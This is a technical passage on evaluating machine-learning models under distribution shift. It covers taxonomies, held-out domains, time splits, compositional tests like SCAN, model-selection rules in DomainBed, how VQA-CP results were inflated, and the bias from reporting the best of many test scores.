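Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, classified 619 experiments from 449 papers on how language models cope with new data. Their scheme, the GenBench taxonomy, has five axes:

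| Axis | Options |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical use; comparison with human learning; whether the model learned the intended task; fairness |
| Type of generalisation | New combinations of known parts; grammatical structure; other tasks; other languages; other domains; robustness to accidental patterns in the training data |
| Type of shift | In the inputs; in the right answers; in both; several shifts at once; or merely assumed |
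| Source of the shift | Natural differences between datasets; a natural dataset split on purpose; natural data paired with generated data; generated data only |
| Locus of the shift | Between pretraining, training and test data, or several of these |

For example, the HANS test from McCoy and colleagues measures robustness to accidental patterns. Its shift is in the inputs, it pairs natural training data with generated test data, and the shift lies between the fine-tuning data and the test data. (Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in the right answer to a given input, which is concept shift in the terms used so far.)

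Experimenters have more control over the shift when they generate test data than when they use a second natural dataset. Two natural datasets usually differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a drop in accuracy. Generated data can differ in only one way, which makes the cause clear, but the result is less realistic than one from natural data.

The locus of a shift matters most for models pretrained on huge collections of text, because a test set may differ from the fine-tuning data and still resemble something in the pretraining data. Hupkes and colleagues call a shift "assumed" when researchers have neither checked it nor based it on earlier work, often because they have no access to the training data. An evaluator who can't inspect the training data should say that the shift is assumed.

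*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift, which helps in choosing test examples. Both involve features of the input that do not determine the right answer, such as the background behind an animal. In a diversity shift, some of these features occur in only one of the two distributions, as when a new camera faces a snowy landscape and no training camera did. In a correlation shift, the features occur in both distributions but their relation to the labels changes, as when bushes appear behind bobcats in the training images and behind coyotes in the test images.

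Let $p$ be the training distribution, $q$ the test distribution and $z$ such a feature. Let $\mathcal{S}$ contain the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the distributions, and $\mathcal{T}$ those that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} \lvert p(z) - q(z) \rvert \, dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_{y} \lvert p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z) \rvert \, dz$$

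Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution.

In the toy example of bobcats and coyotes, the integrals become sums. In a region where the pattern is reversed, bushes and rock are still equally common, but the background matches the animal in 10% of pictures instead of 90%. For each background, the probability of each animal changes by 0.8, so $D_{\text{cor}}$ is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8 and $D_{\text{div}}$ is 0. Where the background is unrelated to the animal, $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0.4. In a region where every picture shows snow, $D_{\text{div}}$ is 1 and $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0, because no background occurs in both distributions.

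The background model would fail in all three regions, but a more realistic model might handle only one of the two kinds of shift. Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with a range of methods designed for new distributions, using datasets each dominated by one kind of shift. Most of the methods beat ordinary training on at most one of the two groups of datasets. The researchers recommend testing on both groups.

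They also estimate the two quantities from data. They train a neural network to tell training examples from test examples, measure how densely each set covers the features the network has learned, and apply the formulas. By this estimate, Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images show mainly diversity shift, while Colored MNIST shows mainly correlation shift. In Colored MNIST, researchers tinted handwritten digits red or green so that colour predicts the label, then flipped the relation in the test set. The estimate requires labelled examples from both distributions, so it is better for describing an existing test set than for predicting what data from a new hospital will be like.

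### Holding out whole domains

If a dataset records where each example came from, the builder can reserve every example from certain hospitals, cameras or users for the test set. This directly tests whether a model will work on new sources of the same kind.

Koh and colleagues built WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets with splits of this general type. They chose shifts that substantially lower the accuracy of standard models and that resemble ones that occur in practice. They also required training data from several domains, so that a model has a chance to learn what varies between them. Because they selected for large drops, WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often a shift lowers accuracy. For example, they tested and rejected driving scenes from other places and times, and Amazon and Yelp reviews from other product categories and years, because accuracy did not fall appreciably.

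One of the ten, Camelyon17-WILDS, concerns breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. It contains about 450,000 small image patches from 50 microscope slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model has to decide whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour tissue, which is true of half the patches. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides.

Koh and colleagues built a training set of 302,436 patches from three hospitals. They used a fourth hospital for validation and a fifth for testing, and held back another 33,560 patches from the training slides. They picked the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, so it is closer to a hard case than to a typical new hospital.

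The camera-trap dataset has many more domains, and Koh and colleagues divided them at random. They trained on 129,809 images from 243 cameras, validated on images from 32 other cameras and tested on images from another 48. They also held back images that the training cameras took on other days. They kept images from the same burst in the same split, and removed test images of species that the training set lacked so that the test would not mix a new distribution with a new task.

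| Test data | Tumours, accuracy | Animals, macro F1 | Animals, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the training hospitals or cameras | 93.2% | 47.0 | 75.7% |
| New hospital or cameras, used for validation | 84.9% | 37.4 | 62.7% |
| New hospital or cameras, used for testing | 70.3% | 31.0 | 71.6% |

The tumour detector lost about 23 points at the test hospital but only 8 at the validation hospital, so a team with just one new hospital could have found either a large drop or a small one. Part of the difference arose because Koh and colleagues stopped training when accuracy at the validation hospital was highest. Accuracy at the test hospital also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten random seeds. Koh and colleagues ask anyone who submits results on this dataset to use ten seeds instead of the usual three.

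For the animals, the size of the drop depends on the metric. Macro F1, which weights all species equally, fell by 16 points, while accuracy fell by only 4. Accuracy was also lower on the validation cameras than on the test cameras, partly because a smaller share of the validation frames were empty. Macro F1 is more relevant to an ecologist who monitors a rare cat, and accuracy to one who wants to discard empty frames.

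Results also depend on the training set-up, so a claim about "a model trained on three hospitals" is too vague without it. Ye and colleagues report 94.7% for ordinary training on Camelyon17-WILDS, 24 points above the figure from Koh and colleagues. Koh and colleagues trained their network from scratch and excluded methods that alter the colours of training images from their main comparison. Ye and colleagues adapted an existing software package that by default starts from a pretrained network and varies the colours, which may explain much of the difference.

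Holding out domains is easy when the records exist, but it leaves less data for training. Having too few domains is a more serious problem. The method also fails if the domains are not really separate, for example if two hospitals send their slides to the same laboratory for staining and one hospital is in the training set while the other is in the test set.

### Separating a shift from a harder test

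A model may do worse at a new hospital because the hospital is unlike its training data, or because that hospital's slides would be hard for any model. Let $A(P, Q)$ be the accuracy of a model trained on distribution $P$ and tested on distribution $Q$. The usual comparison trains once on $P$ and tests on both. Its gap is the sum of two parts:

$$A(P,P) - A(P,Q) = \big[A(P,P) - A(Q,Q)\big] + \big[A(Q,Q) - A(P,Q)\big]$$

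The first bracket compares models that each had training data from the distribution they are tested on, so it reflects the difficulty of $Q$. The second bracket changes only the training data, which isolates the effect of the shift. Koh and colleagues recommend measuring the second bracket whenever possible. Their example is a program that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. If it is trained on European fields and tested on more densely planted North American ones, its accuracy will fall even if the shift itself does no harm, because crowded heads are harder to tell apart.

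Measuring $A(Q,Q)$ properly requires as much labelled data from the new place as from the old ones, and people rarely have that much. Koh and colleagues therefore mix some data from the test distribution into the training set and test on the rest.

In the tumour dataset, they moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, a difference of 11.9 points, which is just over three standard errors with ten seeds for each figure. This probably underestimates the part of the gap caused by the shift, since one slide is far less than a full training set. So at least about half of the 23-point gap comes from the shift, and the rest could come from either the shift or the difficulty of the new hospital's slides. The experiment also shows that a model of this kind can do better on those slides.

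Koh and colleagues did not run this comparison for the camera traps. They argue that cameras assigned at random should be about equally difficult on average, so the ordinary comparison is fair. That is reasonable with 48 test cameras. They also note that cameras vary considerably and that a matched comparison would still be useful.

The matched comparison can prevent researchers from mistaking another cause of a performance gap for a distribution shift, as one dataset that Koh and colleagues rejected shows. It records pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and the model predicts whether the person had one. Performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations, but training models specifically on the groups or places with the worst results did not reduce the differences. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records for these groups were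 noisier, possibly because of biased policing. More training data from the same groups would not have fixed that, and Black and Hispanic pedestrians already made up more than 90% of the stops.

### Holding out a later period

Most models are trained on past data and then used on new data, so a test set split by date often matches the claim being tested better than a random split does. Splitting this way requires only reliable dates.

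FMoW-WILDS, another of the ten datasets, contains satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use. Koh and colleagues trained on images from before 2013, validated on 2013 to 2015 and tested on 2016 and later. They scored each model by its accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst. That accuracy was 32.3% with the old training data and 48.6% when they replaced half of it with images from the test period, so the change in period lowered accuracy by at least 16 points.

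Region and time also interacted, with differences between regions appearing only on the later images. A team that tested the effect of region only on old images, and the effect of time only on the average across regions, would have missed the problem. This is a good reason to test the combination of shifts that users will meet.

A drawback of splitting by date is that the newest and most relevant data cannot be used for training. A team can retrain on all the data after the test, but the score then applies to its training procedure and not to the exact model it releases.

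The main weakness of testing on one later period is that it provides only one example of how the data can change. If a hospital replaces its records system in 2027, a test on 2026 data will not include the resulting shift. A period with little change can also make a fragile model look stable. Repeating the split at several cut-off dates helps somewhat, if the data go back far enough.

### Holding out combinations, lengths and ranges

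To check whether a model has learned a rule, such as how the parts of a sentence combine, researchers can train it on some combinations of parts and test it on new combinations of the same parts.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni did this with SCAN, which they introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). SCAN is an artificial language of 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice and walk left" means jump, jump, turn left, walk. They trained recurrent neural networks, the standard design for such problems at the time, and split the commands in several ways:

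| Split | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 99.8% |
| Train on sequences of up to 22 actions, test on 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| Train on "turn left" only by itself, test it inside longer commands | 90.3% |
| Train on "jump" only by itself, test it inside longer commands | 1.2% |

The training data for the "jump" split included "walk twice", "run twice" and the word "jump". A person who knows these can follow "jump twice", but the networks almost never could, despite near-perfect accuracy on the random split. They did much better with "turn left" because the training data also included the action of turning left in many other commands, such as "walk left".

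Later systems solved SCAN. In 2020, Chen and colleagues reached 100% with a neural network that controls a symbolic machine. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou and colleagues gave an OpenAI language model 14 worked examples that showed how to break a command into shorter ones and translate them in turn. It got at least 99% right on every split, including the length split. With ordinary step-by-step examples, the same model got 16%.

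These results are not quite comparable to a high score in 2018, because the worked examples supply part of the rule that the test was meant to check for. The language model had also learned from vast amounts of text and code, so "jump" was hardly a new word to it, and SCAN had been public for four years. In GenBench terms, the locus of the shift had moved from between training and test data to between pretraining and test data, where outsiders could not inspect it.

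Researchers can also split natural data by length or structure. Hupkes and colleagues cite studies that put the longer sentences of a translation dataset in the test set, or removed certain grammatical constructions from a language model's training text. Removing constructions is rarely possible for the largest models, because it requires training the model again.

For tables of numbers, a builder can hold out ranges of values. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski et al., 2026) cut connected regions out of the middle of 40 datasets and used them as test sets. If this leaves many small gaps in the training data, a model can fill each one in from nearby training points, and the test is nearly i.i.d. A gap creates a real diversity shift when it is as wide as the bumps in the curve the model has to learn.

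One way to build such a test set is to search for regions where trained models do badly, so that the splits get progressively harder. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but the resulting scores don't estimate ordinary performance. A region chosen because one model does badly on it may also make comparisons with other models unfair to that model.

Test sets that hold out structure give the clearest evidence of whether a model has learned a rule, but the weakest evidence of how useful it will be in practice. A model can fail the "jump" split and still be useful, because common verbs seldom appear only by themselves in ordinary text.

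### Leaving out a whole dataset

When several groups have collected data for the same task, a team can train on all the datasets but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each dataset. The held-out dataset will differ from the training data in its sources, formatting and annotator instructions, which stay the same in a random split of a single dataset.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared this protocol with the usual ones for classifiers that label prompts to a language model as malicious or harmless. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets. The classifier was a logistic regression on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. Its score is the AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen malicious prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one.

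| Protocol | AUC |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation (train on four fifths of the shuffled data, test on the rest, five times) | 0.996 |
| Official test splits, which six of the datasets have | 0.997 |
| Leaving out one dataset at a time | 0.912 |

The classifier ranked about 4 pairs in 1,000 wrongly under cross-validation and 88 in 1,000 on a dataset left out of training. Results on the official test splits did not reveal this problem because each split came from the same source as some of the training data, even though its makers had set it aside in advance. With three other language models in place of Llama, the gap between cross-validation and leaving a dataset out was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

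One likely reason is that 11 of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier that recognises the dataset can label its prompts correctly from that alone. Fomin trained a second classifier on the same activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time. But the gap in accuracy also appeared on mixed datasets, averaging 12.5 points across five of them.

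The six datasets with official test splits also provide something close to Koh and colleagues' matched comparison, because the test data come from the same dataset in both conditions while the training data change. On one dataset, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included other examples from that dataset and 69.1% when they did not. On another, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. The match is imperfect because Fomin used different samples from each dataset in the two conditions, but a 25-point gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

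The pooled AUC of 0.912 combines the scores of 17 classifiers, each trained on different data, so a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. Fomin reports that the best threshold for calling a prompt malicious varied widely between the datasets left out. Some of the loss may therefore come from scores that are too high or too low for a whole dataset, rather than from worse ranking within it. Either problem will hurt users who have to fix a threshold in advance.

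Holding out each of $K$ datasets in turn takes $K$ training runs, which is trivial for logistic regression but may take too much compute for a large network. The result also depends on the collection. If several datasets were built with the same method or contain examples copied from one another, the held-out dataset is not really new and the test is too easy. If the datasets are unlike the prompts that real users send, the result could overestimate or underestimate performance on those prompts.

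A related approach is to collect a new test set with the original procedure, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. This deliberately keeps the differences between the new and original test sets small.

### Examples that experts write or edit

The methods described so far rely on differences that the data happen to contain. Experts who suspect a particular shortcut can write examples on which it fails, as McCoy and colleagues did with HANS.

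Researchers can also edit existing test examples, as Gardner and colleagues proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). Someone who knows the task well makes a few small changes to a test example that usually change the right answer. For instance, they might change "a plot full of surprises" in a film review to "a plot free of surprises", which turns praise into a complaint. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Because nearly everything else stays the same, a model that relies on the topic, length or general tone of the review will give the same answer to both versions and get one of them wrong.

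Gardner and colleagues had experts build contrast sets for ten language datasets, including film reviews and reading comprehension. Models scored up to 25 points lower on them than on the original test sets. Strict scoring gives credit only if the model gets every version of an example in a set right. On questions with two possible answers, a model that ignores the edited words then scores zero on any set in which the answer changes, though its plain accuracy could still be 50%.

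These tests are usually small because expert time is expensive. If an expert writes four versions of each of 200 reviews, the test has 200 independent units, not 800, and the margin of error should be calculated accordingly. The test also covers only the weaknesses that the experts thought of. A high score means that the model avoids those mistakes, and the mix of examples can't be used to estimate how common such cases are in use. Keeping only the edits that one existing model gets wrong biases comparisons against that model.

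### Corrupting inputs

The easiest way to build a shifted test set is to corrupt an existing one. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to the ImageNet test images at five levels of severity. The labels stay the same, so nobody has to collect or annotate new images, and comparing the levels shows how quickly accuracy declines as severity increases. Each corrupted image has a clean original, which makes it easy to attribute a drop in accuracy to the corruption.

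This works well if the corruption matches a known problem in use. Koh and colleagues cite a study in which training on artificially blurred images improved accuracy on naturally blurred photographs. For the tumour slides, where staining is known to be the main difference between hospitals, varying the colours artificially would be a sensible first test.

Good performance on corrupted images does not reliably carry over to other shifts, however. Applying a filter to a photo of one valley cannot reproduce the change to another valley with different animals. Koh and colleagues also cite evidence that models that withstand corrupted images can still lose accuracy on images from another dataset, and that a method that helped on a standard image dataset consistently hurt performance on satellite images.

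Severe corruption can also remove the information the task requires, so the builder should check that people, or a model trained on corrupted inputs, can still do the task.

### Splitting data from twelve hospitals

Suppose a team has 480 slides, 40 from each of twelve hospitals, and every slide comes from a different patient. Hospitals 1 to 6 use scanner X, 7 to 10 use scanner Y, and 11 and 12 use scanner Z. Hospitals 3 and 4 share a staining laboratory. The team wants to claim that a model trained on slides from six hospitals detects tumours at other hospitals in the same country without using any data from them, including hospitals with a scanner absent from the training slides.

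| Hospitals | Slides | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 10 | 168 | Training |
| 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 10 | 36 | Validation inside the training distribution |
| 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 10 | 36 | Test inside the training distribution |
| 5, 9 | 80 | Validation at new hospitals |
| 2, 8, 11, 12 | 120 | Test at new hospitals |
| 2, 8, 11, 12 | 40 | Training data for the matched comparison only |

The claim covers a new scanner, so both hospitals with scanner Z go into the test set. If the team used one of them for validation, it would choose its model partly on images from scanner Z, and the scanner would no longer be new. Hospitals 2 and 8 use familiar scanners, so the team can use them to measure how much performance drops at a new hospital when the scanner is not new.

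The team draws the test and validation hospitals at random within scanners X and Y, because it might otherwise pick hospitals that are convenient or that look odd. It treats hospitals 3 and 4 as one unit in the draw, because training on one would expose the model to the other's staining. It keeps all patches from a slide in the same split, and would do the same with all slides from a patient if any patient had several.

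The two sets of slides held back from the training hospitals give the ordinary i.i.d. result. For the matched comparison, the team replaces 40 randomly chosen slides among the 168 training slides with the 40 reserved slides from the test hospitals, then trains a second model. It tests both models on the same 120 slides. Suppose the original model scores 92% on the training distribution and 78% at the new hospitals, and the second model scores 88% at the new hospitals. Then at least 10 points of the 14-point drop come from the shift, apart from sampling error. The second model is only for measuring the shift, and the team should not release it with the first model's score.

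If the claim also covered future years, the team would train only on slides from before a cut-off date. It would then report results on later slides from the training hospitals separately from results on later slides from new hospitals, to separate the effect of time from the effect of changing hospitals.

Four test hospitals are still very few. Even if they were a random sample of the country's hospitals, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 68 points for average accuracy across hospitals, so the team should report each hospital's accuracy as well as the mean. It could get twelve results by holding out each hospital in turn, and Koh and colleagues do something similar with groups of countries in a dataset on poverty. That takes twelve training runs, and the results measure the training method rather than one finished model. The team would also have to hold out the two hospitals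 with scanner Z together. Otherwise, one would be in the training data when the model was tested on the other, and the results wouldn't support the part of the team's claim about new scanners.

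## Training and choosing a model without using the test distribution

The team with twelve hospitals now has to train its model and decide which version to test at hospitals 2, 8, 11 and 12. Training involves many settings, such as how strongly to vary the colours of the slides and when to stop, so the team will probably train dozens of versions. If the test were i.i.d., a version that did well on the validation examples should also do well on the test, because both sets would come from the same distribution. But this test set is shifted, and the only labelled data sure to resemble it is the test set itself. If the team uses that data to choose a model, it is no longer testing on a new distribution.

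Validation data that doesn't come from the test distribution can mislead, as it did in the toy example and with D'Amour and colleagues' BERT models. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that such data cannot in general identify the best model. Validation and test scores often rise together, but Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which one falls as the other rises.

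### Why a method needs a selection rule

Researchers have designed many training methods for new domains, and most have their own settings to choose. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that let the same final classifier work best in every training domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compares it with ordinary training on Colored MNIST, the tinted digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each domain. IRM scored 52.0% and ordinary training 51.5% when the settings were chosen on data from the training domains, but 67.7% and 57.8% when they were chosen on data from the test domain.

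IRM's lead is half a point or ten points, depending on the selection rule. Selecting models on validation data from the training domains favours those that use colour, which IRM is supposed to prevent. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore call a method incomplete unless its inventors specify how to choose its settings. Any such choice depends on an assumption about the new domain, and these methods are meant to supply a good one.

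### The three rules in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed for comparing training methods under three rules for choosing a model. One of its seven image datasets is PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. Suppose the sketches are the test domain.

Under *training-domain validation*, researchers hold back 20% of the photographs, paintings and cartoons. They train 20 models with different random settings on the rest and choose the one that does best on the held-back images. This is reasonable if the new domain resembles the old ones.

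In *leave-one-domain-out validation*, researchers train three models with each setting. Each model trains on two domains, such as photographs and paintings, and is scored on the third, such as cartoons. The researchers pick the setting with the best average score and retrain with it on all three domains. This method treats domains as draws from one population, as hospitals in a country might be. It takes about three times as many training runs as training one model per setting, and it chooses the setting using models trained on two domains, although the final model trains on three. The twelve-hospital team, like WILDS, uses a variant that needs fewer training runs because the same domains are always reserved for validation. The team reserves hospitals 5 and 9.

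Under *test-domain validation*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz choose the model that does best on a labelled sample of sketches. They call this an oracle and reject it as a way to benchmark methods, but it gives an idea of how much a better selection rule could help. To limit how much information from the test domain could influence the choice, they trained every model for a fixed number of steps and scored only its final version, so each method was scored on the test domain 20 times. They tried restricting the number of labelled test examples instead, but the results varied too much.

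Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared 13 specialised methods with ordinary training, which pools the examples from all training domains and minimises the average error. They used each domain in turn as the test domain. They ran the whole comparison three times, each time with new random settings, starting weights and data splits, and trained 58,000 models in total. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training.

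| Selection rule | Colored MNIST | Beery and colleagues' camera traps | Mean of the other five | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 51.5% | 46.1% | 73.7% | 66.6% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 36.7% | 41.4% | 72.8% | 63.2% |
| Test-domain validation | 57.8% | 53.0% | 74.0% | 68.7% |

The rule for choosing a model made little difference on five of the datasets. But on the camera traps, choosing settings with data from the test cameras raised the score by 7 points, so the 20 settings included better ones that selection on the validation data missed. Leave-one-domain-out validation did worst on Colored MNIST, which has only three domains, so each model in the comparison had trained on just one.

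CORAL, which aligns the mean and covariance of a network's features across domains, had the highest average under all three rules for choosing a model. It beat ordinary training by 0.9 points under training-domain validation, 1.8 under leave-one-domain-out and 0.5 under test-domain validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point, which is inconsistent with the 1.8-point gain, but they found none of the improvements statistically significant.

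Ordinary training also did slightly better than the best published results, averaging 81.9% across four datasets against 81.6% for the best published method on each. It scored lower on PACS, with 85.5% against 87.8% for a method called RSC, but RSC reached only 85.2% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran it in DomainBed. Much of ordinary training's strength came from the larger network. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised its average by almost 4 points, more than any specialised method did.

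These results show that a new method needs a baseline tuned with equal care. They do not prove that the specialised methods are useless, because the study covered only image classification and many of the methods have settings that make them nearly the same as ordinary training, which makes a tie likely.

### When validation gains carry over

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) measured how much tuning helps as a shift gets worse. Using only data from the training side, they tuned eight methods that predict a range for a quantity such as the strength of concrete. The score rewards narrow ranges that contain the true value. Under the mild shift, the test data mostly cover the same conditions as the training data but in different proportions. Under the severe shift, the test conditions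 are rare or absent in training, as when a model trained on concrete up to 28 days old must predict the strength of older concrete.

The rank correlation between improvement on validation data and improvement on test data was 0.33 without a shift, 0.40 under the mild shift and 0.04 under the severe one. Tuned models beat the default settings in 59% of cases without a shift, 58% under the mild shift and 49% under the severe one. The average effect under the severe shift was zero, but individual effects were large in both directions. For example, using validation data to choose one component of a model improved its score by 60% on data about heating buildings and made it 419% worse on data about ship turbines.

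Knowledge of the subject can sometimes replace validation. A model built from decision trees repeats the last value it learned when an input goes beyond the training range. In the heating data, two such models predicted 22.8 kWh/m² for buildings with 40% glazing, the same as for 25%, but the true average at 40% was 25.4. An engineer who knows that heating load rises with glazing could have predicted this error. The error does not justify ruling out trees in general, since tree-based methods had the smallest average errors under severe shift. For gaps inside the training range, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that a model made of smooth curves lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a tree-based program, on their 40 datasets (p = 0.006).

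If the evaluator has unlabelled inputs from the new place, and only the distribution of inputs has changed, weighting the validation examples can correct for the shift. Let $p_S$ be the distribution of inputs in the validation data, $p_T$ the distribution in the new place, and $\ell$ the error on one example. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

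Suppose night shots make up 10% of the validation pictures from a camera trap but 50% of the pictures from a new camera. Each night shot in the validation data then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each day shot a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. Model A is right on 90% of day shots and 60% of night shots, and model B on 86% and 80%. A is more accurate on the unweighted validation data (87.0% to 85.4%), but B is more accurate on the weighted data (83% to 75%).

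The method fails if the new camera records something that the validation data lacks, because no finite weight can make up for missing examples. It also fails if the right answers change. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that stand in for physical simulations, uses selection rules based on this equation and evaluates each rule together with the training method, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend. Other rules use no labels and rely on, for example, how confident a model is on the new inputs. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* cites several studies in which such scores correlated weakly or even negatively with accuracy.

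### Newer methods and larger models

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and used training-domain validation throughout. The table includes two of the specialised methods, MOOSA and MBCD, and, to show what is achievable, a model trained on the test domain.

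| Task and test domain | Ordinary training | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a new kitchen | 59.8% | 63.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon figures | 68.9% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in another dataset | 65.6% | 66.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

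Dong and colleagues call the gains over ordinary training marginal. That is fair for the second and fourth rows, where MOOSA leads by 2 points and 1 point. In the second row, the standard deviation across random seeds was 1.3 points for MOOSA and 1.6 for ordinary training. "Marginal" is too harsh for the kitchens and motors, where MOOSA gained 4 and 8 points. However, with transformer networks, MOOSA scored about a point below ordinary training on both action datasets. MBCD was the best method for kitchens and the worst for motors. A user has to pick one method before seeing the test scores, so the best score in each row overstates what specialised methods offer.

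Large pretrained models have changed how specialised methods compare with ordinary training more than any training method has. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and captions from the web, scored 91.1% on the human, animal and cartoon actions without training on that dataset. On the kitchens it scored only 33.0%, far below ordinary training. On PACS, *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 98.6% for ordinary training of a single linear layer on top of a large CLIP model, matching the best published method. A specialised method that gives the model each example's domain gained 1.4 points with a small pretrained DINOv2 network, 0.2 with a large one, and nothing with the large CLIP.

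CLIP has already seen cartoons and sketches in pretraining. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) separated a web collection into 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, such as drawings. A CLIP model trained only on the natural images did much worse on renditions. A team that picks CLIP because of its known score on PACS has also used the test domain to select its model, even if it never tuned a setting. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that specialised training that forces CLIP's features to look the same in every domain may erase what it learned in pretraining.

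### How researchers defeated VQA-CP

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture, usually by picking from a list of a thousand or more answers. The standard dataset, VQA v2, has a random split, so a model can do well by learning which answers usually follow the first words of a question. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues rearranged this dataset into VQA-CP, short for "changing priors". They grouped the examples by answer and by the question's opening words, then assigned whole groups to training or testing. An answer that is common after "Is there a" in training may therefore be rare after those words in testing.

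Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found three practices that defeated this purpose:

1. Most of the published methods exploited knowledge of how Agrawal and colleagues had built the test. The answer frequencies in the test are roughly the inverse of those in training, so a method can gain simply by avoiding common answers.
2. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and most researchers used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training.
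3. To check that a method still worked on familiar data, researchers retrained it on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced, and so measured a different model.

To show how much these practices could raise accuracy, Teney and colleagues built deliberately useless methods. One ignores the picture, identifies the type of question from its opening words, and draws a random answer with a probability inversely proportional to its frequency in training. If the training answers for a type are 90% "yes" and 10% "no", it answers "no" 90% of the time. If the test answers are 90% "no" and 10% "yes", it is right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases.

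On the real test, it got 83.3% of yes/no questions and 49.3% of number questions right. The best published methods in the comparison reached 72.8% and 31.1%. On all other questions, where the list of possible answers is long, it scored almost zero.

Another method takes an ordinary trained model and excludes its highest-scoring answer. This raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 43.0% to 82.4%, but it cut overall accuracy from 64.7% to 30.9% on 8,000 examples that Teney and colleagues had held out from the training data.

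A third method, closer to published ones, also trains the model on questions paired with unrelated pictures and penalises it for answering them correctly. With the strength of the penalty tuned on the test set, this method scored 55.4% overall, compared with 52.0% for the best published result and 38.8% for the ordinary model. On the held-back training examples, the penalty lowered accuracy by 10.5 points, from 64.7% to 54.2%. Measured in the customary way, by retraining on VQA v2, the loss appeared to be only 2.7 points.

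A milder penalty gave a more believable result. Scores on hard-to-guess questions rose 2.0 points on the test and fell 2.3 points on the held-back examples. Teney and colleagues recommend reporting those questions separately and testing the same trained model on both kinds of data.

### The best of twenty equal models

Choosing a model by its test score inflates that score, even if nobody exploits the way the test was built. Suppose the hospital team trains 20 versions of its model, each with a true accuracy of 75% at new hospitals. Their measured scores vary independently around 75% with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly what 470 independent test examples would produce. The team reports the highest score.

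If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of $k$ scores exceeds the truth on average by $\sigma m_k$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and

$$m_k = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. For 20 models, $m_k$ is 1.87, so the team will report about 78.7%, which is 3.7 points too high. The reported score has a 97% chance of being at least 2 points too high. On a fresh test set, the chosen model would average 75%.

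| Models scored on the test set | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

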